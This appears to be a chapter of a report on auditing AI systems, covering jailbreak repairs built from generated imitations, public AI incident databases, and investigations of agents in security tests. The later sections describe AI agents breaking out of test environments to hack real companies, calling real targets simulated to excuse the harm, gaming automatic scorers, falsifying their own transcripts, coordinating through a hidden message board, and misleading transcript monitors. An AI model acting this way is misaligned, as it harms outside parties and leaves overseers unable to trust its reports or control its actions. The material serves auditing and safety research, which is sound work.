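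The developer in this experiment sees as few as one successful attack per strategy. A language model then writes up to 1,000 imitations of it, in the same style but often with a different forbidden request. The developer builds a defense from these imitations and harmless requests from real users. The researchers compared five kinds of defense, including a list of text patterns and a filter model with additional training.

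The retrained filter worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks by an average of 99.6% and the success rate of unseen variants by 93.6%. The list of text patterns also did well against ordinary attacks, reducing their success rate by more than 93%, but it lost much more of its effect against the variants. A developer who tested the list only on attacks like the reported one would have thought it nearly as good as the retrained filter.

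The imitations accounted for much of the retrained filter's success. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, 12% of all test attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of imitations. The number of imitations had a large effect, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. A developer with a single jailbreak can therefore improve a filter a lot by generating many imitations of it, even with an ordinary model.

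A 93.6% reduction still leaves a determined attacker with a good chance of success. Suppose both kinds of attack originally worked half the time. After the fix, an ordinary attack would work 0.2% of the time and a variant 3.2%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries with ordinary attacks, and a 96% chance with variants.

All five defenses also made the systems refuse harmless requests more often. The increase was smallest for the retrained filter, but the researchers had trained it on requests from WildChat, which they also used to measure refusals. They acknowledge that this probably helped the filter, so the increase could be larger for users whose requests look different. An auditor should measure refusals on harmless requests that the developer didn't use for training, especially ones that resemble the jailbreak's subject,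 such as a request involving a genuine email from a bank.

Peng and colleagues do not recommend relying on fast repairs alone when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because the developer can't respond until someone finds a working attack. Fast repairs suit cases where an attacker needs many answers to do much harm, provided the developer notices the attack early. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defense works might design attacks that get around it. For the same reason, an auditor who has collected relatives of a jailbreak should give the developer only some of them and keep the rest to test the fix.

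## News investigations and the incident databases built on them

A jailbreak gives an auditor a working input, often before it has harmed anyone. A news story usually describes a real victim and setting but leaves out the exact input. A single story may have too little detail to test, so auditors can compare many of them in three public databases.

### How the databases choose and label entries

The AI Incident Database follows the example of aviation, where the industry learns from a shared record of accidents. Anybody can submit a news report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event in which an AI system contributed to harm or nearly did. One check is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. Editors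 normally leave out benchmark failures and errors without consequences. For example, a chatbot inventing a court case doesn't qualify by itself, but it does once a lawyer cites the invented case in a court filing.

The editors write a summary of about 500 characters and name the system, its developer, its deployer (whoever put it to use) and the harmed parties. They do not investigate every allegation themselves, so many titles contain the word "reportedly".

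The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, leaves the selection to software. In mid-November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 entries. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the software works:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the daily events concern AI.
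2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents and hazards. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
3. Another model writes the title, summary and labels from three articles.
4. The software finds the ten most similar existing entries, and a model decides whether to merge the new one with any of them.

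The software collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate entry, so a crash and the lawsuit that follows it could count as two incidents.

The AIAAIC repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on AI's risks to reputations, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. It accepts controversies as well as incidents, such as Adobe's use of competitors' images to train an image generator. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database had only six data fields in common. AIAAIC recorded the country and sector, while the AI Incident Database recorded the harmed parties.

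| Database | Who selects the entries | What it accepts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors, from public submissions | Events in which AI contributed to alleged harm or near harm | Numbered up to 1618 in July 2026 |
| AIAAIC repository | Reviewers, from public submissions | Incidents and controversies | 905 in May 2024 |
| OECD monitor | Language models, from news articles | Harmful events and plausible future harms | About 18,935 in November 2026 |

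These totals overlap and count different things. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the three databases as they stood in September 2026, removing duplicates and OECD entries in which AI had not contributed to actual harm. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 from the OECD monitor.

Auditors need to check the OECD's labels before relying on them. In an entry from November 9, 2026, about a police warning in Hyderabad, the summary mentions significant financial fraud by hackers using AI agents, but the explanation below it classifies the event as a hazard because no harm has occurred so far. Another entry treats a survey of American workers as a single incident. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, left the OECD's monitor out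 of their study because it selects entries automatically and uses a broad definition.

### A few people and newspapers shape the record

Agarwal and Nene found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of May 2024. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which may cover many people, and another was the AIAAIC repository. Without the anonymous entries, the other six supplied 56%. Richards, Benn and Zilka explain in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) that the top submitters were current or former editors of the database. The concentration therefore mostly reflects how much the record depends on what a small staff has time to look for.

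The staff look mainly in the English-language press. The most common sources in 2024 were the Guardian, the Verge, the New York Times and the Washington Post. Richards and colleagues studied 962 incidents from the same database in March 2025 and found that almost all the news reports came from English-language media. AIAAIC had a similar slant, with 47% of its 2024 incidents linked to the United States.

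A cluster of entries in a database can also result from where an editor chose to search. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. Fifteen of them concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed fake videos around the country's election and then searched back through the local press. Other small countries may have had just as many deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) that no editor searched for, so an auditor can't infer from the totals alone that Kosovo had a sudden wave of them.

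Even careful readers can label the same event differently. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read the same ten incident reports and rated the severity of each kind of harm. Their agreement score was only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten incidents are too few for a precise estimate, but the low score is a reason for auditors to be cautious about ranking leads by a database's severity score.

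### What an auditor can take from the entries

The databases are most useful for finding kinds of harm that an auditor hadn't thought of. Atherton's list includes phone scams with cloned voices, invented legal citations, chatbots that reportedly encouraged delusions, and an AI agent that reportedly tried to delete a user's emails after being told to stop. An auditor can go through the list and ask which of these harms the target model could cause.

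Malicious use accounts for 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected. An auditor looking for unprompted misbehavior should exclude most of the malicious-use incidents.

Entries can also reveal a setting that testers have neglected. In 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis reportedly entered light-rail tracks in Phoenix, closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California, and a flooded road in San Antonio. Another Waymo car failed to stop for a school bus, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In each case the car could physically keep going but should have stopped or stayed out. An auditor could simulate roads with barriers, water, rails and stopped buses before knowing whether the four cases have the same cause.

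The entries also show who gets hurt. Li and colleagues examined 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people who had not used the system. An auditor who only checks whether the user got a good answer would miss these harms. A test of a writing assistant, for example, should include requests about a third person and check whether the answers contain false accusations.

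### Why the entries can't supply rates, triggers or causes

An incident count doesn't show how often a system fails, because nobody counts the uses that went well. In May 2024 the AI Incident Database listed Tesla as the deployer in 39 incidents and Cruise, a driverless taxi company, in 12. But Cruise had far more incidents per car. Its recall after an accident in October 2023 covered its whole fleet of 950 vehicles, while Tesla had millions of cars on the road. This doesn't prove Cruise was more dangerous, since its cars drove themselves for much of the day and attracted a lot of press attention.

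Trends in coverage also may not match trends in harm. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can grow because the harm became more common or because editors became more interested in it.

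Slow harms barely appear in these sources. Li and colleagues point out that a database of single events will miss harm that builds up over months, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking. A teenager who becomes a little more dependent on a chatbot each week may never do anything a newspaper would report.

Entries also rarely identify what triggered the misbehavior, because most journalists don't have the system's logs or settings. Atherton and McGregor add that a product may have changed since the incident while keeping its name.

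Companies seldom fill these gaps afterward. Editors had tagged 163 news reports as responses to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% did not meet the database's definition, which requires an official response from the developer or deployer. Many described the reactions of victims or lawmakers, or quoted a spokesperson who blamed someone else. Even the official responses did not explain what the company had learned or would do differently.

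### 1,331 incidents involving children

Jiao and colleagues used all three databases to study harm to people under 18. They found 1,331 incidents, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Two researchers labeled each incident with the harm to the individual child, the wider harm to society, and the one failure that most directly led to it.

The most common harms to individual children were to dignity and identity (475 incidents), mainly through sexualized fake images. Psychological harm, including compulsive use and self-harm, came next with 409. The researchers warn that this ranking reflects what newspapers cover, and that dependence on chatbots is probably heavily undercounted.

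| Most direct failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the product | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's own behavior | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

From this, Jiao and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which usually test a model's answers one at a time, can't by themselves anticipate the harms most often reported for children. They support the argument with three cases:

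- In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of classmates. The girls in the images had never used the app, so no safeguard based on the user's age or consent could have protected them.
- A 14-year-old in the United States died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a relationship can cause harm even if no single message breaks a rule.
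- At a high school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's mistake was an ordinary one, and the harm came mostly from the response to it.

The cases are persuasive evidence of the limits of testing one answer at a time. But Jiao and colleagues did not run any benchmark on the systems involved, so the study doesn't measure how many of the 1,331 incidents better testing could have caught. The share is probably higher than the 15% in the table. For example, Snapchat's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The researchers classified this as a deployment failure because the product was unsuitable for its young users, but a tester could have found it by registering such an account and asking about those topics.

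The line between the categories is also uncertain. The two researchers' agreement score for the type of failure was 0.67, below the usual minimum of 0.80 for firm conclusions. They counted the Baltimore case as a failure of the technology, even though the school and police made it severe.

An auditor can use the three cases to decide how large a test should be. For the image app, it would be enough to test single requests with photographs of consenting adults. For the companion chatbot, the auditor would need to simulate conversations over many sessions. For the weapons detector, the auditor would have to run a drill with the school staff to see what they do after a false alarm.

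### What companies disclose about the same incidents

If companies described their AI failures publicly, auditors would depend less on journalists. US law requires publicly traded companies to file reports telling investors about risks that could matter to them. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these reports covered the kinds of harm in the incident databases. They sorted incidents and reports into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event.

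In 950 of the 1,901 cases (50%), no company involved mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. In 845 cases (44.5%), a company mentioned it both before and after. A company first mentioned it afterward in only 99 cases (5%), and dropped an earlier warning in the other seven.

The filings covered 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation or damage to the news media. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about the first kind of risk but not the second.

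A missing warning doesn't necessarily mean that a company broke the law, since an incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Alphabet. The share of incidents missing from filings also fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the matching was generous, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI output counted as covering every incident of that type. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

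Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), which may be the most important result for an auditor. A filing can show that a company has thought about a type of risk, but it will rarely lead an auditor to a specific fault. Outsiders will usually hear about an incident from the press first.

### What a good news investigation adds

A short news item about an angry customer gives an auditor little more than a complaint does. A news investigation can add full conversations, internal documents and accounts from people who worked on the system.

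Some reporters run tests that an auditor can repeat. One entry in the AI Incident Database describes a 2022 test of TikTok by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. TikTok showed new accounts false or misleading content about the war in Ukraine within an hour of sign-up. An auditor can open new accounts to check whether the result still holds. The auditor should also ask for every test the reporters ran, including those in which nothing went wrong.

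An auditor with the full conversations of all nine readers in the Northmere case could notice that each reader had mentioned retiring. The auditor could then delete that remark, rerun the conversations, and see whether Northmere still comes first.

Internal documents can help show when a fault began and what caused it, which outsiders usually can't see. Suppose the newspaper obtained a February email proposing to add Northmere's brochures to the training data. The plan might never have been carried out, so the auditor should work out what else would be true if it had been. The version from before March 3 should not favor Northmere. If the email also listed brochures from two other fund companies, the assistant might favor them too, though nobody has complained about those yet.

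An insider can tell an auditor where the developer didn't look. For example, a former employee might say that the company tested the assistant only with customers under 40. That would be a good reason to start by testing it with older customers, though it wouldn't prove that they get worse advice. The employee may know about only one team's tests, so the auditor should ask which tests the employee saw and which they only heard about.

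### What authorities did after the reports

Authorities often act before anybody knows what triggered an incident. In December 2025 a driverless taxi run by Hellobike struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China, and the city suspended the service. This removed the immediate danger but didn't explain it, as with OpenAI's return to the old version of GPT-4o. An auditor would still need to find out what the car had failed to detect or predict before anyone could judge whether the service could safely resume.

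In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian health department's website. In response, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had announced an AI safety regulator by November, according to the OECD monitor. The regulator is meant to set strict standards, require companies to report incidents quickly, and impose penalties. If the reporting rule works, Australian auditors could learn about some incidents from the companies, which might have the logs and exact system version that a newspaper lacks.

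When one organization fixes a problem, others may still have it. Richards and colleagues describe how police in Detroit changed their use of facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit. Atherton's list includes a later case in Florida, where police reportedly arrested the wrong man in August 2024 after a false match. An auditor who reads about a change in one city should ask which other police departments use similar systems and whether they have made the same change.

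### From a cluster of entries to three tests

Nine of the 148 entries on Atherton's list concern court documents in which AI assistants put invented cases, false quotations or similar errors. The entries name ChatGPT, Claude Console and the legal research tool Westlaw CoCounsel. They give an auditor strong evidence that the problem occurs, but not that it is more common in law than elsewhere. Court documents are public and opposing lawyers have good reason to check them, while the same error in a private report might go unnoticed.

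An assistant may invent quotations more often when it is given the name of a court decision but not the text. To test this, the auditor could choose 100 real decisions and ask for a quotation from each, once with the text attached and once without. A simple program can check whether the quoted words appear in the decision. The entries don't show whether the lawyers had attached the decisions, so the auditor can't tell which half of the test is closer to how they used the assistant.

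Another hypothesis is that an assistant invents cases when no real case supports the lawyer's argument. The auditor could test this by asking the assistant for cases to support 60 arguments that have them and 60 that, according to an experienced lawyer, have none. The entries don't show whether real cases supported the arguments in the nine documents, but the auditor can partly fill this gap by reading the original filings and asking a lawyer to look for such cases.

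An assistant could also introduce the errors during editing, by changing correct citations while shortening a document. To test this, the auditor could give it 50 documents with verified citations, ask it to cut each by a third, and check every citation in the result. To know whether this happened in the real cases, the auditor would need the earlier drafts, which courts don't normally receive.

For all three hypotheses, the entries don't give the exact version of each product or the number of documents it helped write without errors, so the auditor has no expected failure rate for planning the tests. If none of the 60 unsupported arguments leads to an invented case, the auditor can use the report's earlier rule for clean results to put the failure rate for such requests below 5%. If lawyers made 100,000 such requests a year, there could still be thousands of errors.

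The auditor could start with the quotations, since a program can score them. But Westlaw CoCounsel reportedly produced false quotations too, even though the company behind it has a huge database of court decisions, so not having the text of a decision may not fully explain the problem. The auditor should include CoCounsel in the test and record whether it retrieved the decision before quoting from it.

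## An incident report with logs: searching for the other cases

News stories and database entries rarely include a system's logs. An organization that runs AI agents usually keeps them, so after an incident, whether its own or another organization's, it can search for similar cases. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

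By July 24 Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems. Two of the organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings on July 30. Nobody had complained, so without OpenAI's disclosure the incidents might have gone undiscovered for much longer.

### From 141,000 transcripts to 481 million

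All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Anthropic searched the transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Searching for hacking would have been useless, because the exercises required it.

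The first scan covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, contained break-ins. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic counted them as one incident.

Anthropic had relied on AI agents for this search so that it could publish quickly, and the agents missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, found in those transcripts. It dated from January, earlier than the other three, the earliest of which dated from April.

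| Model | What it did | How it described the target | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise | July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed | Simulated | July |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognized a real company and stopped | July |
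| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outside machine after making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise | August |

The problem with the first scan seems to have been the choice of transcripts, which more careful reading could not have corrected. An auditor can guard against this by getting a list of all runs from a separate source, such as billing records, and checking that the scan covers every one.

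Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (numbers that identify computers on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that this flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again, and Anthropic reports no other case of similar or greater severity.

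### Why a simple signature worked

A signature is a feature of a transcript that a program can recognize without understanding the rest. Internet access was a good signature because a model can't break into a distant company's computers without first contacting them, and the contact tends to leave an address in the transcript. Computers on a closed test network normally have addresses from ranges reserved for private use, so a program can tell these addresses from public ones. Flattery has no such signature because no particular word separates deserved praise from undeserved praise.

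The signature cut the number of transcripts to review by a factor of 52 and didn't depend on the model's own account of events. The second stage was harder, because a reviewer had to decide whether each contact was harmful. If the reviewer had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 1,000, people would have had about 9,200 false alarms to read.

A reviewer can also believe a model's excuses. Anthropic tested this with a separate monitor, an AI system that reads transcripts for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5 had so often written that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the actions, it flagged about 50%. But for the internal research model, removing the reasoning made detection worse, because the monitor had caught that incident only after the model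 eventually wrote about the harm. An auditor should therefore have transcripts reviewed both with the reasoning and without it.

Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of the wider scan. Even a scan that catches only half of incidents would have a 6% chance of catching all four, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the scan. A stricter test would be to have somebody else write altered copies of the incidents, hide them among the other transcripts, and count how many the scan finds.

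A search for the signature would miss harm that doesn't involve the internet, such as a model deleting its user's files. It could also miss a connection made by a program that the model started, if the program did not print the address. And it can't find cases where the underlying habit did no damage. To find those, Anthropic had to search training transcripts for a kind of reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behavior on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. The websites in these episodes really were simulated, so nobody was harmed, and a search for break-ins would have missed the episodes.

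### Replaying an incident with one thing changed

The scans found the incidents but did not show why they happened. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was offline and had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that judgment, partly because of replays.

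In a replay, an auditor cuts a transcript just before an important decision, changes one piece of evidence, and lets the model continue. Repeating this many times shows how often each version of the transcript leads to harm. The method suits language models because most of the information a model has about its situation is in the transcript, so the auditor can return the model to the same position repeatedly.

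Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from the moment the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. In some replays it added technical details suggesting that the systems were real, and in others details suggesting that they were fake. When the details suggested real systems, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have made attacks less common.

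When Anthropic added a blunter line stating that the computer was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route. But in 22% of these replays, it looked for a simulated route instead.

Anthropic also tested whether the model could recognize the evidence. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately, without the history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by a clear judgment that the systems were real. The model could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the long run kept it from doing so.

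One possible reason is momentum. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the decision, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. A test that gives the instruction right before the decision will therefore overstate how well the instruction works during a run of many hours.

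The Opus 4.7 incident looked similar, but the model's behavior depended on different evidence. The model already knew the company was real, so adding a domain record that confirmed it barely changed how often the model acted against the company (69% of replays without the record, 67% with it). A notice on the company's system prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless page reading. A firm message from the operator reduced the rate to zero. An auditor who had studied only Mythos 5 would probably have varied the evidence that the company was real and missed the importance of permission.

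Replays also changed the assessment of the internal research model. In July, Anthropic had cited the model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, but a single transcript can't show whether good behavior was typical or lucky. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. But the chances may not be independent, in which case a model that continues past the first ten actions might continue indefinitely.

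The same model gave up readily when it had a proper way to do so. Anthropic replayed the task from the point where the model's target disappeared, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but the command didn't work.

Asking the model why it acted takes less work than replaying the incident, but the answers are less reliable. Mythos 5 admitted possible real harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note. Opus 4.7 usually claimed to have permission for the attack, but when asked who had given it, the model admitted every time that it had none.

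Replays have their own weaknesses. In the longer ones, another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and its responses may not have matched what the real systems would have sent. Replays also kept the earlier part of the transcript, including harmful steps the model had already taken, which is a particular problem when an auditor puts a new model into an old model's transcript. The newer Claude Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay from the chosen moment in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it almost always went ahead in the internal research model's transcript. An auditor who tried only one of these transcripts would have drawn the wrong conclusion about Opus 5.

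### Rebuilding the scene from the beginning

Anthropic also built new exercises resembling the incidents and ran them from the start with an internal version of its auditing tool Petri, so that the model being tested would not be continuing another model's mistakes. The model could reach the flag only by going outside the permitted systems, and the simulated internet contained companies, software stores and people to deceive.

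Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or faking an identity. Of 150 runs, the share was 82% for Mythos 5. It was much lower for the newer Opus 5 (31%) and Mythos 5.1 (33%), but also for the older Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Mythos 5 is therefore more accurately described as an exception than as part of a steady improvement in Claude models on this test.

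The rates are hard to interpret because in every harmful run, the model had correctly written that at least some of its surroundings were fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. A language model did write the people's messages, and the target model may have detected this.

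The newer models' 30% rate of harmful runs has two possible explanations. The models may have correctly recognized a test and behaved as they would not outside one. Or they may have called the scene a test as a convenient excuse, as Mythos 5 did on the real internet, and happened to be right this time. Both explanations fit the same count of harmful runs. An auditor could distinguish them by making the scene more convincing and seeing whether the rate falls, but a perfect version of this check would require letting the model attack real people.

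Anthropic also found that the newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to act harmfully even when they had concluded the scene was fake. This is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't depend on the models being right about the scene.

The 82% figure is best used to compare models or to check whether a fix worked, though Anthropic warns that the models' exact ranking may depend on how the auditing model works. The figure doesn't estimate how often Mythos 5 does harm in use, because the auditing model was actively trying to provoke bad behavior, and nobody knows how often users set an impossible task with unclear limits.

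### The search for a cause

Replays can identify the conditions for an attack but not where the tendency came from. Anthropic looked for the source in the model's training and found no single root cause.

One suspicion was that training had rewarded the model for making excuses. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes, most often when the model argued that the automatic tests wouldn't check something. If training had been rewarding this reasoning, it should have become more common over time, but it did not.

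Another possible explanation was that Claude trains in so many simulated environments that it assumes it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic considers this possible. But Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 in the rebuilt exercises, even though it excused bad behavior this way slightly more often in certain computer tasks late in training (0.21% against 0.14%).

The best evidence comes from training tasks that Anthropic left out of the released Mythos 5. These tasks taught the model to accept failure when something legitimately blocked the way. Anthropic trained one version with them and one without. It worried that the tasks made the model lazy, its staff found the version without them much more usable, and its safety tests showed only a small difference, so it released the one without the tasks. Later it resumed training from a mid-training copy, using a wider set of such tasks.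 This copy scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. The experiment shows that more of this training would have helped, but it doesn't show why Mythos 5 needed it more than its predecessors.

In a different experiment, on the OpenAI incident, Anthropic built a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face and ran it with eight of its ordinary models. None of them attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to take shortcuts for reward did so in 38% of runs. That makes reward hacking a plausible contributor, at least to attacks of this kind.

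### The UK institute's incident

AISI's incident in July involved the same model, but AISI could not have used the same signature, because it had given the agents internet access to download tools and every run would have matched. AISI began investigating after a security alarm about Tor traffic, then reviewed all 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading.

The review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Counting actions exaggerates the difference between the models, since AISI traces most of the 19 to one agent's long effort to get malicious code accepted. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%).

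Even these runs were not fully independent. One agent published the login details of an account it had created, with instructions for other agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them. An auditor who treated the runs as separate trials could mistake one agent's influence for a general tendency.

AISI's 21% is much lower than the 82% in Anthropic's rebuilt exercises, even though AISI's count included milder actions. The tasks were different, so the two figures can't be compared exactly, but the gap fits Anthropic's warning that its auditing model pushes the rate up.

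AISI first considered whether impossible tasks had caused the behavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended limits. But other agents misbehaved despite having the instructions they needed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one agent wrote that the website it was using was probably real, but still treated two unconnected software developers as part of the exercise.

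In its August report, AISI could not yet say when the agent realized that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examines why Mythos 5 attempted the attack.

Auditors can also use rebuilt scenes to test other companies' models. In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

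### Who else searched

OpenAI's disclosure gave Anthropic a reason to search and something specific to search for. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to review their records. After its own incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 old transcripts containing almost four million messages, iTnews reports. METR (2026) announced on August 31 that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

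Meta and Google later confirmed incidents of their own. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. The timing is consistent with each disclosure prompting the next developer's search, but an alarm or a victim's complaint could also have exposed these incidents. The only direct statement that another company's report prompted a search is about Anthropic.

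Such searches could become routine. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

### When agents tamper with the logs

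METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examines the OpenAI incident, gives a reason for caution about every search described so far. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a security test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

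A search for public internet addresses might have caught the attack but probably not the days of planning before it, because the message board was on OpenAI's own network. Better signs of the planning would have been agents writing to a place they only needed to read from, or the same unusual names appearing in many supposedly separate transcripts.

The agents also tried to falsify their transcripts. They had worked out the correct flags but believed that the scorer would read the transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never set up this check. Some agents found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. METR found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale.

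A signature search depends on the transcript accurately recording what the agent did. Anthropic saw no attempts at concealment in its four incidents, but it judged this from the transcripts. An auditor should compare transcripts with a record that the agent can't edit, such as the network's connection log. AISI's alarm came from this kind of monitoring, so it would have gone off regardless of what the agent wrote.

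METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call often unreliable, and their data lacked some of the relevant activity. After METR pointed out gaps in two early reports, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them more complete data. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published version, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It stands by its findings but acknowledges that its wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

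OpenAI published a 37-page report on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports confirm each other less than independent reports would, because OpenAI drew partly on METR's work and METR relied on data that OpenAI supplied. METR's agreement with Anthropic provides for access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases missing from the transcripts Anthropic chose, which is how the fourth incident came to light.

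## Statistics about outputs: knowing that something changed but not what

Anthropic could search its transcripts for break-ins because OpenAI had just disclosed one. A developer that doesn't know of any incident can still count things in its records and investigate when a number changes. Common counts include how often a word appears, how often the model refuses requests, how many users complain, and how many conversations concern each topic.

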